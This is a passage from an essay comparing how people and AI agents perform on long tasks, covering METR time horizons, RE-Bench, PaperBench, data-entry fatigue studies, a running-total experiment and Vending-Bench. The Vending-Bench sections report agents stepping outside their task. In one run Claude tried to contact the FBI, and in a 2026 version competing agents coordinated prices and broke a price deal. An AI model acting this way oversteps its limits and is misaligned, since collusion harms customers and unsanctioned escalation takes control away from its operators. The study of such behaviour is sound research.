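Most of this difference comes from the slopes of the curves, which make the human-relative horizon a more sensitive measure of the same improvement. If AI models improve by raising a while b stays the same, each doubling of the 50% horizon produces b / (b − b_h) doublings of the human-relative horizon. With GPT-5's slope, that is 0.578 / 0.192, or about three. So if the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the human-relative horizon doubles about every 2.3 months, close to the 1.9 months in the essay.

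If AI slopes also become shallower, growth speeds up further. As b approaches b_h, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing moves towards infinity. An AI model with the human slope and a higher a would beat the baseliners at every task length. The 50% horizon becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, which would mean that longer tasks are no harder for the agent. The essay therefore expects the human-relative horizon to follow a hyperbola,

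H = A / (t_c − t)^m

where H is the horizon, t is the date, t_c is the date at which AI models overtake the baseliners at every length, and A and m set the shape. In a statistical comparison that penalises extra adjustable numbers, the hyperbola received 99% of the weight and an exponential 1%. For the 50% horizon the exponential was slightly ahead, with 55%.

The author, who left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their data were poor, warns that these results depend heavily on which AI models are included. The trend in slopes is also noisy. A reader objected that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on the slope, shows no consistent pattern across OpenAI's models: it was 5.5 for GPT-4, 4.4 for o3 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author replied that a regression on OpenAI's models still shows a statistically significant trend towards shallower slopes (p ≈ 0.04).

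METR found that using a single slope for all AI models gives the best predictions. If AI slopes really don't differ, the human-relative horizon should grow exponentially, and AI models would never outperform people at every task length. Even for the better-studied 50% horizon, the shape of growth is uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

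### From 444 billion minutes to 36

METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 after the author had finished most of the analysis. The model's human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author tells readers not to take the Opus 4.5 figure literally.

Claude's slope was only about 0.02 steeper than the human one. If that gap were twice as large, the curves would cross after half as many doublings of task length, which would reduce the horizon to its square root, about 666,000 minutes or 15 months. If Claude's slope had been 0.03 shallower, the curves would not have crossed at any longer task length. METR reported in March 2026 that a mistake in its fitting procedure had made all its AI curves slightly too shallow. The essay used slopes from before the correction, and even a small error in them could change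 the result enormously.

The human curve is at least as uncertain, so the essay also models stronger hypothetical baseliners. It keeps the human success rate on one-minute tasks at 93% and makes the curve fall more slowly, so that it reaches a chosen rate at 16 hours.

| Human success rate at 16 hours | Human-relative horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | Human-relative horizon, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Projected date at which AI overtakes people at every length |
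|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's curve) | 444 billion minutes | 440 minutes | September 2026 |
| 50% | 35.9 minutes | 39.4 minutes | December 2026 |
| 80% | about 6 minutes | about 13 minutes | April 2027 |

The horizons in the first two rows come from the essay, and those in the last row come from the same formula. If people did a little over twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude's horizon would shrink by a factor of about 12 billion, and Claude would fall slightly behind the model it had seemed to beat. So under this measure, the ranking of AI models can change even when only the human data change.

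The projected dates move by only about seven months, which the author takes to mean that the forecast is fairly robust. But a hyperbola rises almost vertically near its end, so even a huge change in the required level hardly changes the date. The stability of the dates therefore depends on the hyperbola being the right curve. The projections also leave out Claude Opus 4.5, which matched METR's human curve for practical purposes before the first projected date.

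Another problem is that an AI model can lengthen its human-relative horizon by getting worse at very easy tasks. Failures on those tasks flatten its fitted success curve, which can then cross the human curve at a much longer task length. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on one-minute tasks than earlier models, and the shallower slope produced its extremely long human-relative horizon. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, METR turned every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This changed the model's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about nine hours and its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about two hours, which moved the crossing from more than a million years to near 100 hours.

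Comparing success rates at one task length avoids this instability. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. At that length, people have a 35% success rate on METR's curve, while the stronger hypothetical baseliners would reach 61%. Whether Claude or people are ahead still depends on which human data is used, but the gap is at most 15 points in either case.

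### A fixed standard or a human one

METR plays down its human success rates because many baseliners failed for reasons that would not affect an AI model, such as the bonus scheme. Calculating a 50% horizon requires human finishing times but not human success rates. Better incentives for baseliners could still change the recorded times, but not the 50% standard.

A fixed standard also suits METR's main purpose of measuring how fast AI models improve. METR considers the long-run growth rate more important than any one model's exact horizon. For example, the growth rate is similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

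According to the essay, METR's concerns about the baseliners are legitimate and better human data would be valuable. But forecasts that use METR's chart often treat a fixed-reliability horizon of some length as the point at which AI reaches human level. The fixed percentage has no known connection to what people achieve, so the essay argues that even imperfect human data are a better guide. It accepts that a fixed threshold is useful when a job requires a certain reliability, whatever people can manage.

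An agent's 50% horizon alone does not show whether it outperforms people. A two-hour horizon would be poor if skilled people nearly always succeeded at two-hour tasks, but good if they usually failed. METR's human data are too weak to show precisely where the human and agent success curves cross, particularly beyond eight hours. They can support a rougher comparison on shorter tasks, if readers allow for the failures that METR's payment scheme encouraged.

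Fixed-threshold horizons are also uncertain, though much less so. METR found that reasonable alternative curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Using only tasks that METR had kept private reduced the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026).

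### What failed attempts do to the trend

Both measures depend on METR's human times. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in those times affect the results. The reanalysis recalculated the AI horizons and their growth, accounting for failed attempts, the small number of attempts at most tasks, and the uncertainty in estimated times.

Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons, so an error that raises them all by the same percentage cancels out. If two models have horizons of one hour and four hours, raising both by 40% gives 1.4 and 5.6 hours, which are still two doublings apart. Even if GPT-2's horizon rose by 28% and o3's by 47%, this would add only about 0.2 doublings to the nearly 12 that separate them.

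Individual horizons are less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14% once the analysis included uncertainty in the human times. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

An error in human completion times that grows with task length could change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and asked METR for the data. Suppose the baseliners on one-hour tasks are typical, but those on eight-hour tasks are twice as fast. The eight-hour tasks would take a typical baseliner 16 hours, so AI progress from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would be four doublings instead of three. If that took a year, the doubling time would be three months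 instead of four. METR has a similar concern about its longest tasks, because most have only estimated times. If the estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

These two ways of using the human data also treat failed attempts differently. Survival analysis would treat a baseliner who quits after three hours as someone who might have succeeded later, while the human-relative horizon counts the attempt as a failure, which lowers the human success rate that an AI agent is compared with. If most baseliners who quit could have finished, the recorded task lengths are too short, which makes the AI agents' 50% horizons too short. The human success rates are also too low, which may make the agents' human-relative horizons far too long.

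### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

A comparison along the time axis also depends on how closely human time tracks difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the AI models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that each doubling of task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. The average AI slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.6. But on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI model's success, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

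In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined the relationship in more detail using item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated AI models as the candidates and METR's tasks as the questions. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty.

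They tested their curves on task families left out of the fitting. On all 12 measures of accuracy, both versions predicted success better than METR's best logistic version, which uses one slope for every AI model. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, because tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

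The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the curves of recent AI models, which cross the human curve at longer task lengths. But Nguyen and Fithian did not fit the human success data. The human curve may bend at different lengths from the AI curves, in which case a straight line through its log-odds would put the crossing at the wrong task length. For most of the longest tasks, experts only estimated the times, so the fit there mostly shows how difficulty for AI rises with those estimates.

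METR's chart might track AI ability well even if its minutes are not literally correct. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their own analysis, which are not in units of time, to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The two series were almost identical, sharing 99.6% of their variation. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time on tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

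Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability, even if the two series match closely. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as temperature does with degrees Celsius. Whether progress appears to be speeding up can therefore depend on the scale. For example, the same AI models appear to improve more than three times as fast when measured by the human-relative horizon.

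### Whether people have time horizons

A more basic objection is that a time horizon may not describe human ability at all. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), another LessWrong essay, asks what time horizon could account for the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard as Shannon's. Tasks can be difficult because they need physical effort, calculation, persuasion or a new idea, and the time they take does not put these kinds of difficulty on a common scale.

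The essay also objects that METR's tasks have precise instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers can train AI models directly on such problems, so success on them may overstate an agent's ability in work where nobody knows in advance what a solution looks like.

Readers offered two replies to the first objection. One was that a measure can be useful for AI models without explaining differences between people, because the models' abilities may have different limits. For example, working memory helps explain why some people reason better than others, but it might explain little about beings with far more of it. The other was that a steady trend can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows why it holds. The essay's author answered that people are still the main source of evidence about capable agents, so a measure of agency that fits them badly deserves suspicion.

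These replies support METR's 50% horizon more than the human-relative one. METR can use human time as a rough scale of task difficulty for AI models without claiming that each person has a horizon. The human-relative horizon also needs a curve that describes people. METR's human curve depends partly on how well its staff matched people to tasks, so the crossing point could move if the same people attempted different tasks of the same length.

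One reader suggested a comparison that does not use time. It would treat each attempt as a game between a task and the human or AI attempting it, and calculate ratings for both from the results, as in chess. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores work in much the same way, but only for AI models. Adding people would put people and AI models on one scale, but it would still reduce ability to a single number and would need many more human results than METR has collected.

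## People and AI agents given the same number of hours

Researchers can also give people and AI agents the same number of hours on the same problem and compare their scores. This method suits problems where a solution can always be improved, such as making a program run faster, and it doesn't require an estimate of how long the task is. Scores rise with the number of hours allowed, unlike success rates, which fall as tasks get longer.

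### Scores that rise as people slow down

The scores rise because work accumulates. A programmer who gets less done in the eighth hour than in the first still adds to the existing work, and can go back to an earlier version if a late change makes the program worse. The table gives invented scores for a person and an agent.

| Hours allowed | Person's score | Person's gain per hour since the previous row | Agent's score | Agent's gain per hour since the previous row |
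|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The person's gain per hour falls by 30%, yet the score more than triples. A rising score therefore doesn't rule out fatigue. The munitions workers' weekly output also kept growing after extra hours had become less productive. The slowdown doesn't prove fatigue, though, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first.

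METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure AI ability, describes several comparisons based on such curves. One is to find where they cross, which in the table is at about 6.4 hours. Another is to convert the agent's score into the time a person would need to match it:

human-equivalent time = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score after x hours, and s_H⁻¹ gives the number of hours a person takes to reach that score. A person needs about 4.3 hours to match the agent's two-hour score in the table, and about 6.9 hours to match its eight-hour score. The agent is therefore more than twice as fast as a person over two hours but slower over eight.

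### Seven research problems

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR designed RE-Bench for this kind of comparison and published it in 2024. It supplied the eight-hour tasks in METR's original time-horizon study. Its seven problems resemble the daily work of an AI research engineer. Four of them are to repair a model with scrambled word representations, speed up a training script, write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. The other three are to build a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations, train a small model to answer questions better, and write a program that gets a language model to solve coding problems.

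Human experts worked on a problem for up to eight hours. Because one problem might measure seconds and another prediction errors, the researchers put the results on a common scale:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The code that participants receive scores 0, and a strong reference solution prepared in advance scores 1. Suppose the starting script takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. A participant who gets the script down to 150 seconds scores 0.75, and one who beats the reference solution scores more than 1. METR's time-horizon study later discarded most of this detail by converting the scores to pass or fail, with the average human score as the pass mark.

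In a separate note on agents' returns to spending, METR (2026) reports that the agents of the time did better than people when the budget was small and worse when it was large. The agents' scores flattened sooner.

### Four attempts of eight hours

No human attempt lasted more than eight hours, so a human score for a larger budget has to combine separate attempts. A 32-hour budget, for example, becomes four eight-hour attempts, which four people could make on the same day, and only the best attempt counts.

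If a single eight-hour attempt has a 25% chance of matching the reference solution, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The improvement comes from having four tries, each no longer than eight hours. A human lead at 32 hours is therefore not evidence that people can keep up their performance beyond eight hours.

Researchers can combine agents' attempts in the same way, so an eight-hour budget may mean one long run or four two-hour runs. An agent that tends to get stuck may do better with several fresh starts, while a single run is better suited to problems that need a long series of connected improvements.

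METR warns that scoring one long run at several points is equivalent to doing separate runs with different time limits only if the worker ignores the deadline. A person with a week may spend the first day reading and planning, and have produced little by that evening. With only a day, the same person would start on something simpler. METR recommends telling both people and agents their time limit in advance, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

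*PaperBench* (2025) tests how well people and AI agents can reproduce the results of AI research papers. The researchers let the AI model o1 work for 36 hours in a single run and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The model scored higher than the human participants at first, but they overtook it after 24 hours. Human scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because people were still reading the paper they had to reproduce.

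The human hours in *PaperBench* were not continuous work. Participants recorded their active time on a timesheet, and time when their computers ran experiments unattended, such as overnight, also counted. Someone with 24 recorded hours might have been asleep for several of them. *PaperBench* also used the best of three human attempts at each paper as its expert score, which would favour people in a comparison with a single run by an agent.

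### METR's results from November 2026

The agents in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer agents are much stronger. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, publicly available models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours.

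When an agent is ahead at every time budget, its curve does not cross the human one. Researchers also can't convert its score into human time if no person ever reached that score. In these cases, METR suggests comparing what people and agents each need to reach the same score. If a person needs eight hours and an agent needs two, the ratio is four to one, regardless of how the curves continue.

People keep more of an advantage where judgement matters and feedback is slow or unclear, as in METR's tasks of scoring philosophical arguments and designing AI tests. But according to Newsroom America, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

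Part of the reason may be how developers train AI models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm. The same difficulty limits the benefit of repeated attempts. If an agent makes ten attempts to speed up a program, a timer can identify the fastest, but someone has to judge which of ten research proposals is best.

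### Running time and time horizon

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so a model with a 27-hour horizon that works four times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in less than seven hours. METR attributes agents' speed mainly to their taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Many agents also write code faster than people do.

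People and agents don't get equal hours in METR's time-horizon measurements. They generally receive the same instructions and tools, and METR asks the people to finish as quickly as possible. An agent attempts each task six times independently, with limits on running time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR estimates the success rate from all six attempts, not just the best one. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues set the token limits high enough for success rates to stop rising, while the human baseliners were paid for at most eight hours per task.

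A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore wouldn't necessarily tie with a person if both had 27 hours. The person might, for example, use spare hours to produce something better than the task requires.

Agents may also leave much of their time unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes case studies in which agents could check their remaining time, tokens and computing budget at any time, but left most of each unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Another tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left.

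The study attributes this to poor calibration. Agents learn how long work takes from human writing, and they do not seem to recognise that they can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. According to a note on the leaderboard of another test, PostTrainBench, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. If an agent stops early, a score recorded at 100 hours may reflect only 20 hours of work. A flat curve may mean that the agent ran out of ideas or just that it stopped.

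### Parallel work and cost

An hour of an agent's time is also hard to equate with an hour of a person's. The work of eight copies of an agent running from nine to five could be counted as eight hours of elapsed time or 64 hours of total running time. Eight people could also put in 64 hours over the same period, but their wages would be eight times one person's.

METR therefore prefers to compare people and agents by money spent, including the cost of experiments. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which their results are equal. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors gave answers implying that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The estimate is very uncertain.

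METR then ran six agents, which started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. After METR had spent more than $10,000, the agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. At $3,000, an agent would have cut the training time by about 1.2%, equivalent to about 20 hours of human work. Above $3,000, people would achieve more for the same money.

Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR's agents had continuous use of powerful computers and probably ran more experiments than they needed. But METR judged that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

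The runs also show that the best score can mislead. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tests many versions and keeps the fastest will partly select for luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final versions, they were no faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Combining human attempts carries the same risk wherever scores are noisy, and retesting the best attempt corrects for it.

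Even if an agent can beat a person for $1,000, running it twice need not double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds these quickly and cheaply, so a second run finds few that the first one missed. People start more slowly but can find more kinds of improvement. This would explain why agents led early and people led later in the older studies, even if neither got tired.

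The NanoGPT result is less favourable to agents than METR's November findings, but it came from older models and a problem that was unusually hard to improve on, because skilled contributors had already spent more than a year on it and few easy gains remained. A model can outperform a person who is new to a problem and still add little to the work of specialists.

### Eight hours with an AI assistant

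People now do much of this work with AI, so their score after eight hours depends partly on which assistant they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing AI model.

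People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI assistant, so the experiment measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, rather than AI's advantage over unaided work. The speed-up also means that human scores collected a year or two ago may understate what a person can now produce in a working day.

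## Repeating one kind of step for hours: data entry and long model runs

An eight-hour score on a research problem covers many kinds of work, and the last hour rarely resembles the first. Fatigue is easier to isolate when someone repeats one small step thousands of times, such as typing a number into a computer, and a researcher checks every step. AI models can carry out similar chains of near-identical steps, so researchers can track accuracy per step through a single run for both people and models.

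### Typing numbers all day

Healy, Kole and colleagues (2004) tried to bring on fatigue with a data-entry task in *Effects of prolonged work on data entry speed and accuracy*. In the usual version of the task, a four-digit number appears on a screen, and the person types it and presses Enter without seeing the typed digits or finding out whether they were right. *Building predictive human performance models of skill acquisition* (Fu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2006), which Healy co-wrote, charts the first experiment's results over ten blocks of trials. People typed faster as the session went on but made more mistakes. Wrong and extra digits, the most common errors, increased sharply.

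Fu and colleagues reproduced both trends in a computer simulation of a typist. In the simulation, practice merges reading a digit and finding its key into one step, which saves time, while fatigue makes memory for the keys less reliable. A simpler explanation is that people hurried, since faster typing produces more slips even in someone who isn't tired.

A fixed pace removes much of this ambiguity. Rosa and Colligan (1988), in *Long Workdays versus Restdays*, showed young men a new five-digit number every three seconds from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., five days in a row. Nine of the 11 volunteers finished the study. They had already practiced for a full week, so they had little left to learn. Errors, including numbers they failed to complete, were 19% more frequent in the hour ending at 5:30 p.m. than in the hour measured in mid-afternoon. The later hour began right after a half-hour meal break, which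 evidently had not undone the effect of the day.

The typing never lasted more than an hour without a break, so this is mostly an effect of hours on duty. Error rates were also high from the start. Daily averages ranged from 409 to 456 errors per 1,200 numbers, with no statistically significant differences between days.

Rosa and Colligan also gave the men short tests during the working day and at the same hours on rest days. On a reasoning test, average response time fell from 3.0 seconds on the first rest day to 2.3 on the fourth workday, while errors rose from 3.0 to 4.4 per test. They concluded that long days reduced the men's motivation to be careful. Hurrying may therefore be a symptom of fatigue rather than a separate explanation for the errors.

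Experienced typists hold up better over short periods. In *Microbreak length, performance, and stress in a data entry task*, Henning, Sauter and colleagues (1989) studied 20 professional operators in 40-minute periods. Each period had a pause in the middle, which the operators ended when they liked, after 27 seconds on average. In the second half of a period, they made 53 fewer keystrokes (about 2%) and corrected themselves more often, but their error rate did not rise significantly. Henning and colleagues suggest that professionals make an extra effort to keep output up and errors down because employers judge them on both.

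Age may matter too. In *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting*, young adults mistyped more words as the task went on and took longer to notice their mistakes. Middle-aged participants were less accurate at the start, but their accuracy did not decline.

### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a similarly repetitive task for AI models. A model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

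Small differences in accuracy have large effects on such a task. If one mistake ruins a run, the constant hazard model applies with steps in place of hours. At an accuracy of p per step, the success rate falls to s at a run length of

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which half of runs are still flawless | Steps at which 90% of runs are still flawless |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
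| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising accuracy on a single step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the achievable run ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it is not.

A gradual loss of accuracy has just as large an effect. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. The chance of a flawless run then drops below one half at step 29, compared with step 69 if the error rate stays at 1%. Accuracy on step 29 is still 96%.

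Sinha and colleagues found a decline of this kind. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. They also scored each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right, and this accuracy fell as the runs went on.

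However, the steps become slightly harder. The total starts at zero, so the first turn needs only a lookup, but by the fifteenth turn the total usually has three digits. Harder addition could explain part of the early decline.

Sinha and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, typically improve with practice. The data-entry experiments support this for speed but not for accuracy.

### Errors that breed errors

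To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Because they always compared the same turn, the growing total could not explain the differences.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when every earlier answer was correct, which suggests that a longer context (the text a model processes) itself lowers accuracy somewhat. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a history full of mistakes is another mistake. They also report the effect in more realistic tests, including simulated online shopping.

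Increasing model size solved only one of these two problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were correct, but still got worse when those answers contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully remove this decline.

Self-conditioning cannot explain how soon the first mistake comes, because until then the history contains no mistakes. It therefore does not shorten a run that a single error would ruin. It matters more in tasks that can continue after some errors, where one early mistake can lower the quality of everything after it.

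Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded them for correct answers instead of for continuing the text. Another is that their earlier reasoning was deleted after each turn, so they dealt with each turn more independently. Their written reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

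Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not add more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, these results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. GPT-5 would then be less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per step than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it could add 18 times as many numbers. This calculation is rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

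Sinha and colleagues describe these 2025 results as observations about the models of the time, which further training might change. Newer models complete much longer tasks in METR's tests, so they must either make far fewer serious mistakes or repair more of them.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a longer test from the same period, Backlund and Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agents started with $500, and the machine cost $2 a day to operate. They had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run usually took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens.

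The human baseline was one person who knew nothing about the task beforehand and worked on it for five hours through a chat interface.

| | Runs | Average final worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person | 1 | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Two models did better than the person on average, but their worst runs lost money. The person made only one attempt, which can't show how often people would fail, and a model with five attempts has more chances to do badly. The person also got through 67 simulated days, while o3-mini reached 222, which gave it longer to earn.

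Agents tended to stop making sales before the end of a run. Claude's sales stopped, on average, 82% of the way through, while the person was still selling at the end. In its shortest run, Claude tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, announced that it was closing the business and then, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. Other runs failed because an agent forgot an order or kept repeating irrelevant actions.

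If agents rarely recover after going off course, a constant risk of doing so would produce these failures in the same pattern as exhaustion. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context filled up, so lost memory does not seem to be the main cause. Because the work also changes from day to day, the final balance measures declining accuracy much less directly than the running total does.

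Andon Labs has since made the test harder. In the new version, agents run the business for a full simulated year and have to deal with adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2*. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a year. Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The rules and duration are too different to compare this with the person's $844.

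The 2026 report mostly covered the agents' conduct. They began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Newer business tests also give more detail about what happens during a run. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a final result alone shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It tracks performance over time at several vending sites. Another recent test traces gains and losses to particular actions.

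### Agents that give up

A score can also fall because the worker has stopped, as METR found with its human baseliners. Half of the o1 failures that Kwa and colleagues examined were also cases of premature abandonment, although the agents had no bonus to earn by moving to another task.

Stopping early differs from making more errors per step. An agent may do every step correctly and still fail because it declares the work finished too soon. The model can't stop early in Sinha and colleagues' task, because the researchers supply the next word whatever it does. But in Vending-Bench, o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next day, without ordering or restocking, and its net worth fell.

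The case studies of open-ended AI research found that agents in 2026 still stop early in some settings. The suggested cause is that agents misjudge how much they can do in the time left. That mistake could happen as easily in the first hour as in the last.

### Rest and reset

Breaks help people keep up their performance, much as clearing the history helps models. In Henning and colleagues' study, operators' performance declined within each 40-minute period but not significantly from one period to the next, with ten minutes away from the desk in between. *Extra screen breaks are healthy and productive*, from the British trade union federation TUC, describes a US government study of 51 data-entry clerks. Four extra five-minute breaks a day led the clerks to type fast enough to maintain their output despite working 20 minutes less. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from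 the context reduced self-conditioning in models that did not write out their reasoning.

An interruption changes different things in people and models. A model's parameters normally stay the same throughout a run, so its later errors depend on the text it has to process. Researchers can make a model perform badly from the start by giving it a history that contains errors. Correcting that history at turn 100 can undo much of the damage, whereas correcting a typist's earlier entries would not make the typist less tired.

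Data-entry errors also increase when people cannot see what they have typed, and so cannot be copying their own visible mistakes. The closest human parallel in the examination studies is that Indian pupils' scores fell by about two percentage points after a hard question, but discouragement is a likelier cause of that drop.

Some remedies for people and models are even opposites. In *Memory load as a cognitive antidote to performance decrements in data entry* (2016), one group typed each number from memory while looking at the next. In an experiment that limited how long each number stayed on the screen, this extra memory demand eliminated the decline in accuracy. The result fits the view that monotonous work lets attention drift, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that effort simply drains a resource. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues' models became less accurate when more of the earlier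 material stayed in their context.

A reset also erases information that a typist would remember after a lunch break, such as what the job is and where it stopped. The model then has only what it or someone else saved. The agents in Vending-Bench had only the latest 30,000 tokens in context, but they could keep notes in a scratchpad and databases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary on the scratchpad every day but never retrieved one.
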